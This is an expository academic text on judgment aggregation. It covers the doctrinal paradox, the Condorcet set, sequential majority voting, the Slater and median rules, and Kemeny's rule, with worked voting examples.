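Nehring defends unanimity by replying that in many decisions people care about the outcome, and their reasons are only a means to judging it. He gives the example of two partners who would share the profits of an investment that repays ten times its cost if two independent events both occur and fails otherwise.

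| | First event | Second event | Both events | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner 1 | 90% | 10% | 9% | do not invest |
| Partner 2 | 10% | 90% | 9% | do not invest |
| Average of the estimates | 50% | 50% | 25% | invest |

If the partnership averages the estimates for each event, it invests against the wishes of both owners, and nobody else has a stake in the decision that could justify overruling them. Nehring concludes that unanimity should carry great weight when members share an interest in the outcome, but little when they share a responsibility for it, as judges do towards the parties. He places other cases in between, such as referees who all reject a paper for different faults, or a panel that decides whether to license a drug. Members who care about the premises themselves may also be willing to have their unanimous conclusion overruled. Judges, for example, may accept an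 unwelcome verdict to set the precedent they want on negligence.

Nehring assumes that the members know one another's judgments and have nothing left to discuss, which excludes cases where unanimity results from ignorance. In an example from Mongin, two people each privately draw a ball from an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones, and an observer asks each whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd. Someone who has drawn a white ball will say odd, because the other ball is probably black. If both say odd, the observer knows that both balls are white, so the number is even. Once the two hear each other's answers, they will change their minds.

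Mongin also applies his argument to cases without uncertainty. In one such case, everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The "cynics" want only the first effect and the "sentimentalists" only the second, but both groups support the bridge because each thinks its gain outweighs its loss. Mongin again holds that their agreement has no force. His argument is less convincing here, because nobody is mistaken and nobody would withdraw support on learning more. Coalition partners who vote for a joint program often accept what they dislike to get what they want. Mongin does leave room for such decisions, because his claim concerns what an observer should conclude from people's preferences. He separates it from the principle of democratic sovereignty, under which a government should carry out what its citizens unanimously decide.

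### Which rule people prefer

Experiments suggest that most people have no firm view on the two rules. *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?*, a 2007 paper by the psychologist Bonnefon, describes a study in which 1,092 people read about seven administrators deciding whether to move an employee to a new position that required two qualities. Four administrators saw the first quality in the employee and four saw the second, but only two saw both. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether the administrators should vote on the whole profile or on each quality. Bonnefon varied whether the position was coveted or unwanted, and whether the two qualities often go together.

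| Position | Required qualities | Share preferring a vote on each quality |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | young and trilingual | 35% |
| Unwanted | young and experienced in management | 42% |
| Coveted | young and trilingual | 50% |
| Coveted | young and experienced in management | 52% |

Participants leaned towards the procedure that would give the employee the position, which was a vote on each quality. They also favored this procedure somewhat more when few candidates could be expected to have both qualities. Neither effect was large. How simple they found each procedure mattered much more, and on average they found a single vote on the profile simpler.

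Bonnefon (2009), in *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, then tested whether the same person would switch procedures. In the first experiment, 260 people saw seven experts' opinions on whether an employee was competent and motivated, with the same pattern of votes. After two unrelated tasks, they saw the same table with "incompetent" and "unmotivated" replacing the original words. Sixty-one percent followed the votes on the separate qualities with the positive words, and 45 percent did with the negative ones. In the second experiment, 244 people had to decide whether an employee was competent *or* motivated. Three of the seven experts accepted each quality, and five accepted at least one. This time 57 percent followed the vote on the conclusion with the positive words, and 44 percent did with the negative ones.

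In both experiments the shift again favored the employee, but everyone saw the positive version first, which may have contributed to the shift. Both of Bonnefon's studies used only two criteria, and in each case some experts accepted the conclusion, so the studies do not show how people would react if a procedure overruled everyone.

Earlier research on juries gives the premise-based rule some support. Bonnefon cites a 1983 finding by Hastie and colleagues that juries worked more thoroughly and were more satisfied with their deliberations when they first sought agreement on the facts than when they argued mainly about the verdict. Kameda found in 1991 that people who disagreed with the group's judgment were more willing to accept it if the group had discussed the separate elements.

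Kornhauser and Sager propose that a court vote on which method to use whenever the two conflict. Bonnefon's results raise a problem for this proposal. The judges would know which verdict each method produces, and if they leaned towards the method whose result they preferred, as his participants did, the vote would largely become a vote on the verdict. In the contract case, Judges 2 and 3 would then choose the conclusion-based rule, and the defendant would win.

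## Keeping as many majority verdicts as possible

Premise-based voting works only if the group can say which questions are reasons and which are conclusions. Ministers who disagree about that, or voters who rank candidates, need another way to resolve conflicts between majority verdicts. One proposal is to overrule a majority only where consistency requires it.

Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2014) argue in *The Condorcet set* that conflicting majorities still rule out many positions, even if they do not single one out. They are replying to the political scientist William Riker, who wrote that majority rule is "theoretically confused" when no alternative beats all the others, and thought nothing could be salvaged from it in that case.

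### The Condorcet set

Suppose the group has an odd number of members, so that no votes are tied. A rational judgment set belongs to the *Condorcet set* if no other rational judgment set agrees with the majority on all the same questions and on at least one more. In the contract case, three of the four rational judgment sets are in the Condorcet set.

| Position | Majority verdicts it keeps |
|---|---|
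| contract, breach, liable | contract, breach |
| contract, no breach, not liable | contract, not liable |
| no contract, breach, not liable | breach, not liable |
| no contract, no breach, not liable | not liable |

The position in the last row drops out because two others each keep the same verdict and one more. The remaining three are the judges' own opinions, and none of them keeps every majority verdict that another keeps. Membership in the set depends on which verdicts a position keeps, so a position that keeps three majority verdicts can belong alongside one that keeps five. A rule that counts the verdicts kept is stricter.

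Nehring and colleagues arrive at the set by asking which positions best represent the voters. One position is more representative than another if its answers have at least as many supporters on every question and more on some. They show that only agreement with the majority matters for this comparison. They argue that a group is not following its majorities if it could raise the support for its position on one question without lowering it on any other. They aim only to say what following majorities means, and they leave its justification to political philosophy.

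If the majority set is consistent, it is the only member of the Condorcet set, because it keeps every majority verdict. Lang and colleagues confirm that the rule that returns the whole Condorcet set is majority-preserving even when votes are tied. If the majority set is inconsistent, it contains a minimal inconsistent set of three or more propositions. For each proposition in that minimal set, some position in the Condorcet set gives it up and keeps the others, so the Condorcet set has at least three members. Every position in the Condorcet set follows the majority on questions that are not part of such a conflict.

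### Voting on the questions in turn

Legislatures and boards rarely settle connected questions all at once. Under *sequential majority voting*, a group takes the questions in some order and accepts each majority verdict unless earlier decisions rule it out. The three judges could take their questions in six orders, but the result depends only on which question comes last.

| Last question | Outcome |
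|---|---|
| Liability | contract, breach, liable |
| Breach | contract, no breach, not liable |
| Contract | no contract, breach, not liable |

The court follows the majority on whichever two questions it decides first, and must then overrule the majority on the third to comply with the law. Premise-based voting is this procedure with liability decided last.

The three outcomes are exactly the positions in the Condorcet set. Nehring and colleagues give a short proof that, on every agenda, sequential voting can lead to every position in this set and to no others.

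- Suppose that a sequence led to a position x outside the set. Some rational position y then keeps all the majority verdicts that x keeps, and more. Take the first question in the sequence on which x goes against the majority and y does not. On all earlier questions, x and y give the same answers. Since y is consistent, the earlier decisions did not exclude the majority verdict on this question, so the group would have accepted it.
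- Let x be any position in the set, and let the group vote first on the questions where x agrees with the majority. These verdicts are consistent with one another, so the group accepts them all. Each of the other majority verdicts must contradict them, or some position would keep more verdicts than x. The group therefore has to give x's answer to every remaining question.

The size of the Condorcet set shows how much the outcome depends on accident if history determines the order of the questions, or how much power the chair has if a chair determines it. A chair who knows how everyone will vote can choose an order that leads to any position in the set.

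How much the possible outcomes can differ depends on the agenda. Suppose a council divides 30 million among several projects by voting on "at least 1 million for the library", "at least 2 million for the library" and so on. The majority verdicts give each project the median of the amounts that the councillors want for it. If these medians add up to 32 million, the council has to cut 2 million in total. The order of the votes determines only how the cut is divided among the projects, so no project can lose more than 2 million. When a group ranks options, by contrast, a single majority verdict that is inconsistent with the others can be enough to make every pairwise comparison depend on the order of the votes.

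### Overruling everyone

The earlier example with four alternatives is a case of this kind. One third of the voters rank them a, b, c, d, another third b, c, d, a, and the last third c, d, a, b. All voters prefer c to d. Majorities of two thirds prefer a to b, b to c, b to d, c to a and d to a. Reversing the verdict on a and b gives the consistent ranking b, c, d, a.

A ranking is in the Condorcet set exactly when a majority supports the order of each pair of neighbors in it. If majorities support all these pairs, their verdicts together entail the whole ranking. If a majority prefers the lower of two neighbors, swapping them adds a majority verdict and leaves the order of every other pair unchanged, so the original ranking is not in the set. Five of the 24 rankings pass this test. The group can vote on the six pairs in 720 different orders, and the table shows how many of these orders lead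 to each ranking.

| Ranking | Majority verdicts kept, out of 6 | Voting orders that lead to it, out of 720 |
|---|---|---|
| b, c, d, a | 5 | 348 |
| a, b, c, d | 4 | 116 |
| c, d, a, b | 4 | 116 |
| c, a, b, d | 4 | 96 |
| d, a, b, c | 3 | 44 |

The last ranking is the one that puts d above c, overruling every voter. If the group drew the order of votes by lot, it would have about a 6 percent chance of ending up with this ranking.

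The Condorcet set can also exclude a ranking that is arguably better than some it includes. The economists Dasgupta and Maskin proposed ranking alternatives by the number of others they beat and breaking ties with the Borda count. Here this gives c, b, a, d, which respects the voters' unanimous verdict. This ranking is not in the Condorcet set because majorities prefer b to c and d to a. Nehring and colleagues conclude that the method is not genuinely majoritarian. One could also conclude that a genuinely majoritarian ranking is sometimes worse than one that is not.

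Nehring and colleagues proved that sequential voting can overrule a unanimous verdict if and only if the agenda has a minimal inconsistent set of four or more propositions. In a set of three, two earlier decisions force the third. The majorities behind those two decisions share at least one voter, who must agree with the third, so the overruled verdict was not unanimous. In a larger set, three voters can each reject a different one of three propositions and accept the rest of the set. If they vote on this set before any other propositions, and take a unanimously accepted proposition last within the set, they have to reject it.

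In a footnote, Lang and colleagues cite this theorem with a bound that is one too low. The contract agenda, whose largest minimal inconsistent set has three members, shows that three is still safe. The majority verdicts there conflict only when the three judges hold the three different opinions from the original case, which have no verdict in common.

### Rankings, classes, committees and budgets

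The theorem makes it easy to check particular agendas. The table also shows, in its last column, whether the group can protect every unanimous verdict by fixing a suitable order of votes in advance.

| Agenda | Size of the largest minimal inconsistent set | Every order respects unanimity | Some order does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking N alternatives | N | if N is at most 3 | always |
| Sorting N objects into classes | N | if N is at most 3 | always |
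| Choosing J members from K candidates | the larger of J + 1 and K − J + 1 | if J and K − J are both at most 2 | only if every order does |
| Dividing a budget among D claimants | D | if D is at most 3 | only if every order does |

The entries for budgets assume that the budget has at least D² units, which it does if the units are small enough.

In rankings, conflicts come from cycles, and a cycle can run through all N alternatives. Agreement among the voters can shorten the cycles. Suppose a town decides whether to build a swimming pool and how much money to keep, and everyone prefers more money to less for any given pool decision. Each possible pool decision then appears at most once in a minimal inconsistent set, so the set's size depends on the number of designs and not on the number of possible sums. With two designs, there are three possible pool decisions, including no pool, and sequential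 voting never overrules a unanimous verdict. With one design, majority verdicts never conflict, and the town builds the pool if a majority prefers the pool and the remaining money to the whole budget.

Experts who sort objects into classes face a similar problem, because being in the same class is transitive. Suppose one expert puts a, b and c together and leaves d alone, a second leaves a alone and puts b, c and d together, and a third pairs a with b and c with d. Majorities judge that a belongs with b, b with c, and c with d. If the experts vote on these pairs first, all four objects end up in one class, even though every expert separates a from d.

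If a committee must have two members, chosen from five candidates, A to E, any four rejections form a minimal inconsistent set because they leave only one candidate. Suppose that all three voters want E, and that the first also wants A, the second B and the third C. If they vote on A, B and C first, each loses by two votes to one, so D takes the second seat although nobody wants D. A committee with at most two members and no minimum size avoids this problem for any number of candidates, because judgments then conflict only when three candidates are accepted.

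Majority votes on a budget can also give all the money to a project that nobody wants to fund. Suppose that a third of the councillors want to spend all 30 million on a library, a third on a park and a third on a school, and nobody wants to spend anything on a stadium. If the council settles the projects one at a time, with the stadium last, majorities refuse money to the library, the park and the school, which leaves all 30 million for the stadium.

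### Choosing the order in advance

A group cannot put its unanimous verdicts first, because it has to fix the order of its decisions before it knows the votes. When ranking alternatives, it can still protect those verdicts by comparing one alternative with all the others, then a second with all those that remain, and so on, skipping any comparison that earlier decisions have settled.

To see why this works, suppose that everyone prefers c to d, and that the group starts with an alternative x. The group places each of the other alternatives above or below x by majority vote. If d ends up above x, then a majority prefers d to x. Those voters also prefer c to d, and therefore c to x, so c ends up above x too. The first round therefore never puts d above x and c below it. If c and d are on the same side of x, the group divides that side in the same way. Eventually it either places c and d on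 different sides, with c above d, or compares them directly and unanimously chooses c.

A similar procedure works for classes. The group puts an object x in a class with every object that a majority matches with x, then repeats this with the remaining objects. If everyone separates a from d, they cannot both join x, because some member would belong to both majorities and so put a and d together. If everyone puts a and d together, the same people match each of them with x, so both join x or neither does.

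For rankings, this kind of order preserves more than unanimous verdicts. An alternative x *covers* another alternative y if x beats y and everything that y beats. If all voters prefer x to y, then x covers y, by the argument about c and d. Nehring and colleagues prove that these orders rank x above y whenever x covers y. Their result extends a voting method that the political scientists Shepsle and Weingast described in 1984. The two methods choose the same winner, but with ten alternatives the older one uses 511 pairwise comparisons and the new one only 45. The new one also produces a complete ranking.

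Even with this protection, whoever fixes the order still influences the outcome. In the four-alternative example, c wins if the group starts with a, a wins if it starts with b, and b wins if it starts with c or d. Alternative d never wins, because c covers it.

For committees of a fixed size, no order protects unanimous verdicts better than any other. The rules of the election treat all candidates alike, so if one order can overrule a unanimous verdict, swapping the candidates in the profile shows that any other order can too. For the committee of two, the example with five candidates shows that always taking the candidates alphabetically can overrule a unanimous verdict, and reversing the names in the example shows the same for the reverse order. The result also holds for budgets, though the proof is harder.

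### When no order helps

Nehring and colleagues also show that no order protects all unanimous verdicts if the agenda has an *exposed* set with four or more members. A minimal inconsistent set is exposed if a single set of answers to the remaining questions on the agenda stays consistent whichever member of the set one rejects. For any order, suppose that everyone accepts the member of the set that comes last, equal blocs of voters each reject a different one of the other members, and everyone agrees on the remaining questions. The group then accepts all the other members of the set and has to reject the last one, even though everyone accepts it.

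The tort court is an example. It must award damages exactly when there was a duty of care, negligence and causation. These four questions are the whole agenda. No questions remain outside the set containing the three premises and "no damages", so that set is automatically exposed. Voting on the premises first can lead the court to award damages that all three judges would refuse. Voting on damages first can instead lead it to reject a premise that all three accept.

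| | Damages | Duty | Negligence | Causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Sequential vote, from left to right | no | yes | yes | no |

The court now has majority support for refusing damages, but it has to deny causation, which all three judges accept. Some would find this less troubling than an award that no judge supports, since only the parties' money is at stake. But a finding about causation may matter in later cases.

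Rankings escape the impossibility because their long cycles are not exposed. A cycle in which a is above b, b above c, c above d and d above a leaves open how a compares with c. If the group drops "d above a", the remaining verdicts require a to be above c, but if it drops "b above c", they require c to be above a, so no single answer fits both cases. When a group may leave alternatives unranked and only has to avoid cycles, "neither is above the other" fits both, so all cycles are exposed and no order works for four or more alternatives.

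The condition does not cover every failure, and no one knows exactly which agendas have a safe order. In 2013, Nehring and colleagues offered two conjectures about agendas of pairwise judgments that must be transitive. The weaker one is that a safe order exists if every rule besides transitivity concerns a single pair of alternatives, such as "if a is equivalent to b, then b is equivalent to a". The stronger one is that a safe order exists even if some of these rules involve different pairs, as long as each rule connects only two propositions.

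They considered the bolder conjecture much less likely to be true, and illustrated the difficulty with *separable* rankings. Suppose a town has three possible projects and voters rank the eight combinations of them. A ranking is separable if preferring to have a project or not doesn't depend on which of the others are built. Suppose each third of the voters dislikes a different project and likes the other two, but every voter dislikes their bad project enough to prefer no projects to all three. If the town first compares building all three with each option that leaves out just one, building all three wins each time by two to one. Since the town's ranking must also be separable, the town has to prefer having each project whatever else is built. It therefore ranks all three projects above none, even though every voter prefers none.

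In this example the town follows the kind of order that protects unanimity for ordinary rankings, but the example does not show that every order fails. However, in the 2016 journal version of their paper, Nehring and colleagues report an impossibility result for separable rankings. That result seems to refute the bolder conjecture, because separability connects only two propositions at a time. The cautious conjecture appears to be open.

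### A fixed order as a rule

If a group always takes its questions in the same order, sequential voting becomes an ordinary aggregation rule with a single outcome on each profile. Peleg and Zamir (2018) recommend using a fixed order in *Judgments aggregation by a sequential majority procedure*. They think each problem has a natural order, which in the contract case puts liability after the contract and the breach. Their rule accepts the majority verdict on any question that earlier decisions leave open. If the vote on an open question is tied, the group accepts the proposition rather than its negation.

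They prove that this is the only rule with rational outcomes that satisfies five axioms:

- *Anonymity*: exchanging two members' judgment sets does not change the outcome.
- *Restricted agenda*: adding questions at the end does not change the answers to earlier ones.
- *Restricted monotonicity*: if the group accepts a proposition and one more member comes to accept it, changing no other view, the group still accepts it.
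- *Independence of past deliberations*: the verdict on a question depends only on the members' votes on it and on the group's earlier decisions, not on the members' votes on earlier questions.
- *Limited neutrality*: if all members agree on the earlier questions and both answers are still open, then reversing every vote on the question reverses the verdict, unless the vote is tied.

The argument relies mostly on the fourth axiom. When a question is open, this axiom lets us replace the members' earlier judgments with the group's own, so that any combination of votes on the question becomes possible. The group then faces a simple choice between two options, and a theorem May proved in 1952 shows that majority voting is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, monotonicity and neutrality.

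In a group with an odd number of members, a dictatorship satisfies every axiom except anonymity. In a group with an even number, anonymity follows from the other four axioms. The rule treats all members equally, but not all questions, so exchanging two questions can change whether the defendant pays.

The rule violates independence but satisfies a weaker condition of the kind Dietrich proposed. Dietrich takes as given which propositions are relevant to which, whereas Peleg and Zamir derive this from the logic of the agenda and the order of the questions. An earlier question is relevant to a later one if an answer to it, possibly together with answers to other earlier questions, can force an answer to the later one. Questions linked by a chain of such steps also count. The group's verdict on a question then depends only on the members' views about that question and those relevant to it. If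 the court votes on liability last, the contract and the breach are relevant to liability, but liability is not relevant to them. If it votes on liability first, liability becomes relevant to the contract. Because this kind of relevance depends on the order, it cannot justify the choice of order.

The rule also requires checking at every step whether the earlier decisions settle the question. This is hard to compute on some agendas, but Nagai and Ono found a shortcut for judgments of necessity on a ring of worlds, where rules that are neutral and respect unanimity are dictatorships. Each proposition there states that p holds at certain worlds. A set of decisions is consistent if every rejected proposition mentions at least one world that no accepted proposition mentions, so a program only has to check whether the accepted propositions together mention every world in a rejected one.

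Fixing one order guarantees respect for unanimity only when all members agree on everything. With an even number of members, it can fail even on the contract agenda. If Judges 2 and 3 sit alone and vote on liability last, Peleg and Zamir's tie-breaking makes the defendant liable, although both judges hold that the defendant is not. Their rule therefore also violates majority preservation, since "not liable" is the only verdict with a majority and is consistent by itself. Returning the whole Condorcet set avoids this, because every position in it then includes "not liable", but it leaves the two judges with three positions to choose from.

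## Choosing the position with the most votes in total

The Condorcet set often leaves a group with several positions, each overruling different majorities. One way to choose among them is to count every overruled majority as a loss and take the position with the smallest total loss. The group must then decide whether overruling a majority of six to five is as bad as overruling one of nine to two.

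The *Slater rule* chooses the rational judgment set that keeps the largest number of majority verdicts. The *median rule* also takes the size of the majorities into account. It adds up the votes for all the propositions in each rational judgment set and chooses the set with the highest total.

Suppose eleven judges hear the contract case. Four find the defendant liable, five see a contract but no breach, and two see a breach but no contract. The majorities are 9 to 2 for the contract, 6 to 5 for the breach and 7 to 4 against liability.

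| Position | Majority verdicts kept | Votes in total |
|---|---|---|
| contract, breach, liable | 2 | 9 + 6 + 4 = 19 |
| contract, no breach, not liable | 2 | 9 + 5 + 7 = 21 |
| no contract, breach, not liable | 2 | 2 + 6 + 7 = 15 |
| no contract, no breach, not liable | 1 | 2 + 5 + 7 = 14 |

The first three positions tie under the Slater rule. The median rule returns only the second, which rejects the finding of breach, the verdict with the narrowest of the three majorities. Overruling a majority lowers a position's vote total by the majority's *margin*, which is the number of votes for the verdict minus the number against it. The margins here are 7, 1 and 3, and the median rule picks the rational position whose overruled majorities have the smallest total margin.

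The median rule also minimizes disagreement. The eleven judges give 33 answers, so a position that matches 21 of them conflicts with 12, and the position with the most votes always has the fewest conflicts. On a single numerical question, such as the sum of damages, the median amount minimizes total disagreement, which fits the rule's name. Lang and colleagues found the same rule in the literature under several other names, including "prototype" and "simple scoring rule".

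For rankings, the median rule becomes *Kemeny's rule*, which chooses the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise comparisons, counted across all voters. In the earlier example where voters split into thirds over the order of a, b, c and d, one voter from each third gives 18 comparisons in total. Kemeny's rule chooses b, c, d, a, which agrees with 12 of them, while no other ranking agrees with more than 11. The Slater rule chooses it too, because it also keeps the most majority verdicts. If the group wants only a winner, and the only constraint is that some alternative beat all the others, the Slater rule becomes Copeland's rule, which elects the alternative that wins the most pairwise votes.

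Both rules are majority-preserving. On any question without a tie, the majority answer has more votes than its opposite, and on a tied question both answers have the same number. No position can therefore do better than one that gives the majority answer on every question without a tie. If the majority set is consistent, its completions are the positions that do this, so they share first place under both rules and every other position does worse.

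### When narrow majorities outweigh a unanimous one

Both rules can overrule a verdict that every member accepts, as in this story based on an example that Lang and colleagues use for the Slater rule. Three auditors agree that money has been stolen from a company. For each branch, they also judge whether the manager is dishonest, whether the accountant is dishonest, and whether, if money was stolen, at least one of the two must be dishonest.

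| | Money was stolen | If so, the manager or the accountant is dishonest | The manager is dishonest | The accountant is dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Auditor 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Auditor 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no | no |

The four majority verdicts form a minimal inconsistent set. If the group accepts the theft, it must overrule one two-to-one majority at every branch. If it denies the theft, it can keep all the other verdicts, because in ordinary logic a conditional is true when its "if" part is false. If the auditors disagree in the same way at k branches, accepting the theft keeps 1 + 2k majority verdicts and gets 3 + 5k votes, while denying it keeps 3k verdicts and gets 6k votes.

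| Branches | Verdicts kept if the group accepts the theft | Verdicts kept if it denies the theft | Votes if it accepts | Votes if it denies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 13 | 12 |
| 3 | 7 | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 | 9 | 12 | 23 | 24 |

With two branches, the Slater rule denies a theft that all three auditors believe happened, while the median rule accepts it. With three branches, the median rule returns 28 tied positions. One denies the theft, and the other 27 accept it, one for each combination of the three ways of settling each branch. With four branches, the median rule also denies the theft.

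The result has some merit as a compromise. With four branches, a group that denies the theft disagrees with each auditor on exactly five of the thirteen questions. If it accepts the theft and blames the manager at every branch, it agrees with Auditor 1 on everything and disagrees with each of the others on eight questions. But the auditors were asked what happened, and the denial is hard to defend as a finding of fact. None of them believes there was no theft, and the group reaches that conclusion only to avoid overruling narrow majorities on other questions.

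Giving larger majorities more weight delays this outcome but doesn't prevent it. If the loss grew with the square of the margin, a unanimous verdict among three people would weigh as much as nine majorities of two to one, and the group would deny the theft from the tenth branch on. With the cube, it would deny the theft from the twenty-eighth. The group will affirm the theft however many branches there are only if a larger majority outweighs any number of smaller ones, as it does under the leximax rule.

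### Merging groups

The best-known argument for the median rule is that it satisfies *reinforcement*, a condition on groups that merge. If two benches consider the same case separately and some positions are outcomes for both, the combined bench must return exactly those positions. The median rule does this because votes add up. A position with the highest total on both benches also has the highest combined total, and any position with less than the highest total on either bench has a lower combined total.

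The Slater rule violates reinforcement even on the contract agenda. Suppose two judges on a bench of five find the defendant liable, two find a breach but no contract, and one finds a contract but no breach. The majority verdicts are inconsistent, and the Slater rule returns all three positions. On a second bench of three, two judges find a contract but no breach and the third finds the defendant liable. The majority verdicts are consistent here, so the outcome is "contract, no breach, not liable". This is the only outcome the two benches share, so reinforcement requires it to be the only outcome for the combined bench. But the combined bench of eight accepts the contract by 6 to 2, accepts the breach by 5 to 3 and rejects liability by 5 to 3, and the Slater rule again returns all three positions. It gives the 4 to 1 vote for a breach on the first bench the same weight as the 2 to 1 vote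 against it on the second.

Of the seven majority-preserving rules that Lang and colleagues compare, only the median rule satisfies reinforcement.

The same idea is too demanding when applied to single judgments. *Judgment Aggregation for Multiagent Systems* (Slavkovik 2012) includes a proof by Jérôme Lang that no majority-preserving rule always keeps a judgment on which two merging groups agree, if the requirement also covers judgments that follow from their positions. Ten people judge p, q and "p or q". Two accept both p and q, two accept only p, two accept only q, and four accept neither.

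- Divide them into two groups of five, each with one person who accepts both, two who accept neither, and two who accept only q (in the first group) or only p (in the second). The first group's majorities accept only q and the second's accept only p, so both groups hold that exactly one of p and q is true.
- Divide them again, with the two who accept both and one who accepts only q in a group of three. Its majorities accept both p and q, and those of the other seven people accept neither. Both groups now hold that p and q are either both true or both false.

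The ten people together would have to hold both views. Ordinary reinforcement does not lead to this contradiction because it applies only when the two groups share a complete position.

Nehring and Pivato (2018), in *The median rule in judgement aggregation*, find reinforcement more convincing when the group is looking for a compromise than when the votes are evidence for an outside observer. In a compromise, each member's burden is the number of questions on which they have to give way, and a position that minimizes the total burden in each of two groups also minimizes it in both together. Now suppose the votes are evidence, one half of the population is unanimous on a question, the other half is almost evenly split, and the same position looks most plausible in each half. The whole population then has a clear majority on that question but is not close to unanimous. This is a different kind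 of evidence from what either half provided, so another position may look more plausible.

For this second purpose they offer a different argument, which keeps the population fixed. If a change of opinion in one part of the population tips the balance from one position to another, that change should favor the second position whatever the rest of the population thinks. Together with a continuity condition, this principle implies reinforcement.

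The margin is exactly the right measure of evidence if judges are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated. Each vote for a verdict then multiplies its odds by the same factor, for example 7/3 for judges who are right 70 percent of the time. One verdict of three to nil is therefore as strong as three separate verdicts of two to one together, and the median rule treats these as tied in the auditors' case. But the auditors' verdicts are not separate evidence, because each auditor's view of the conditional follows from his or her other answers. Counting it as a further vote counts some evidence twice.

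### Supermajority efficiency

Nehring and Pivato derive the median rule from a principle about large and small majorities. For each size of majority, count how many of a position's verdicts have a majority at least that large. If another rational position has at least as many such verdicts at every size, and more at some size, the group should not adopt the first one. Positions that survive this test are *supermajority efficient*. On the bench of eleven, "contract, no breach, not liable" keeps majorities with margins of 7 and 3, while "contract, breach, liable" keeps majorities with margins of 7 and 1, so the test excludes the second position. The Slater rule fails the test because it returns that position as one of its tied results.

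Sometimes the principle alone determines the outcome. If members approve or disapprove of each candidate for a committee of fixed size, and no two candidates have the same number of approvals, the only efficient committee consists of the most approved candidates. There is still only one efficient committee if it must include, say, at least two scientists and two historians. That committee has the two most approved candidates in each discipline, and the other seats go to the most approved of those who remain. With overlapping quotas for discipline, rank and gender, several committees may be efficient, and the median rule chooses the one with the most approvals in total.

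The principle does not settle the auditors' case. Accepting the theft keeps one unanimous verdict, denying it keeps more verdicts overall, and neither position does at least as well as the other at every size of majority. Nehring and Pivato propose a stronger principle, *ensemble supermajority efficiency*, which applies the same test to several decisions on the same agenda at once. Suppose that in one case a rule keeps a majority with a margin of 9 and gives up two with margins of 5, and in another it gives up a majority with a margin of 10 to keep two with margins of 4. Each choice passes the original test by itself. Together, however, they keep margins of 9, 4 and 4, while the opposite choices would have kept 10, 5 and 5, so the stronger principle rules out this combination.

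If a rule satisfies the stronger principle and is *continuous*, meaning roughly that a tiny change in the distribution of opinions cannot make a position win unless it was already winning or tied, it must be an *additive majority rule*. Such a rule assigns a value to each margin, adds up these values over all questions, and chooses the position with the highest sum. Squaring or cubing the margins gives rules of this kind. Among them, only the median rule, which makes a margin's value proportional to its size, also satisfies reinforcement. Nehring and Pivato's main theorem is that the median rule is the only rule that satisfies ensemble supermajority efficiency, continuity and reinforcement. It holds for all agendas on which no question's vote count follows from the others by a fixed linear formula.

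All three conditions are necessary. A rule that cubes the margins before adding them violates only reinforcement. Rules that give points to whole judgment sets, as the Borda count does for rankings, satisfy reinforcement and continuity but usually fail the efficiency condition. The median rule with a fixed way of breaking ties violates only continuity.

### Whether the requirements conflict

Young and Levenglick proved a similar theorem for rankings in 1978. They showed that Kemeny's rule is the only one that respects consistent majorities, satisfies reinforcement and treats all alternatives alike. Their conditions are weaker than Nehring and Pivato's, but their proof relies on the symmetries of rankings, which most agendas lack.

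The conflict with unanimity does not arise for rankings, because Kemeny's rule respects every unanimous comparison. If all voters prefer x to y, exchanging the two in any ranking that puts y above x increases its total votes.

- The ranking gains every vote on the comparison of x with y.
- Take any alternative z that lies between them. Before the exchange the ranking had y above z and z above x, and now it has x above z and z above y.
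- Everyone who prefers y to z also prefers x to z, since they prefer x to y. Everyone who prefers z to x also prefers z to y. The exchange therefore loses no votes on these comparisons.
- No other comparison changes.

The new ranking has more votes in total, so the old one was not an outcome of Kemeny's rule. The same argument, with majorities counted instead of votes, shows that the Slater rule also respects unanimity on rankings.

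For the auditors, ensemble supermajority efficiency, reinforcement and continuity conflict with proposition-wise unanimity. Their agenda is varied enough for Nehring and Pivato's theorem, so with four branches these conditions force the group to deny the theft. But majority preservation is much weaker than ensemble supermajority efficiency, and the auditors can combine it with reinforcement and unanimity by weighting the questions differently. If the question of theft counts double, accepting the theft gets 26 votes and denying it gets 24. On this agenda, giving that question a weight greater than a third of the number of branches preserves every unanimous verdict, and the weighted rule still satisfies majority preservation and reinforcement.

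Weights cannot always make the median rule respect unanimity. Suppose that a society of five people will appoint either a committee of three, chosen from eleven candidates, or no committee at all. All five want Eva, and each also wants two others whom nobody else wants. Appointing nobody gets 40 votes, because four people oppose each of the ten other candidates. Any committee with Eva on it gets 39, so the median rule appoints nobody. If the candidates have different weights, the rule still appoints nobody whenever the candidate everyone wants has the smallest weight.

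Every rule that treats the candidates alike fails on this agenda. Suppose such a rule respects unanimity. Then some committee that includes Eva, say Eva, Finn and Gita, is an outcome for the five members.

- By exchanging the candidates' names, one can construct a second group of five in which everybody wants Finn, and a third in which everybody wants Gita, such that the same committee is an outcome for each group.
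- Merge the three groups. By reinforcement, the committee must be an outcome for all fifteen people.
- Eva, Finn and Gita each have seven votes out of fifteen, five from one group and one from each of the others. Every other candidate has three. Majorities therefore reject all eleven candidates, which is a consistent result, so majority preservation requires the society to appoint nobody.

So majority preservation, reinforcement and proposition-wise unanimity are compatible on rankings, and also on the auditors' agenda if the group gives more weight to one question. They are incompatible on this agenda unless the rule favors particular candidates. The argument does not exclude a rule that favors candidates in some way other than by weights. It does show that no better way of counting could fix the median rule's trouble with unanimity while keeping the other two conditions.

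### The list of questions

When a rule adds up votes over questions, repeating a question can change the result. On the bench of eleven, the median rule finds a contract but no breach, and the defendant wins. If the agenda contained the question of breach four times in slightly different words, the position that finds liability would get 37 votes and the one that finds no breach 36, so the defendant would lose. Slavkovik calls such logically equivalent questions *clones* and shows that they also affect the Slater rule. With the three original judges, that rule returns three tied positions, but if the agenda contains a second version of the question about the contract, it returns only the two that find a contract.

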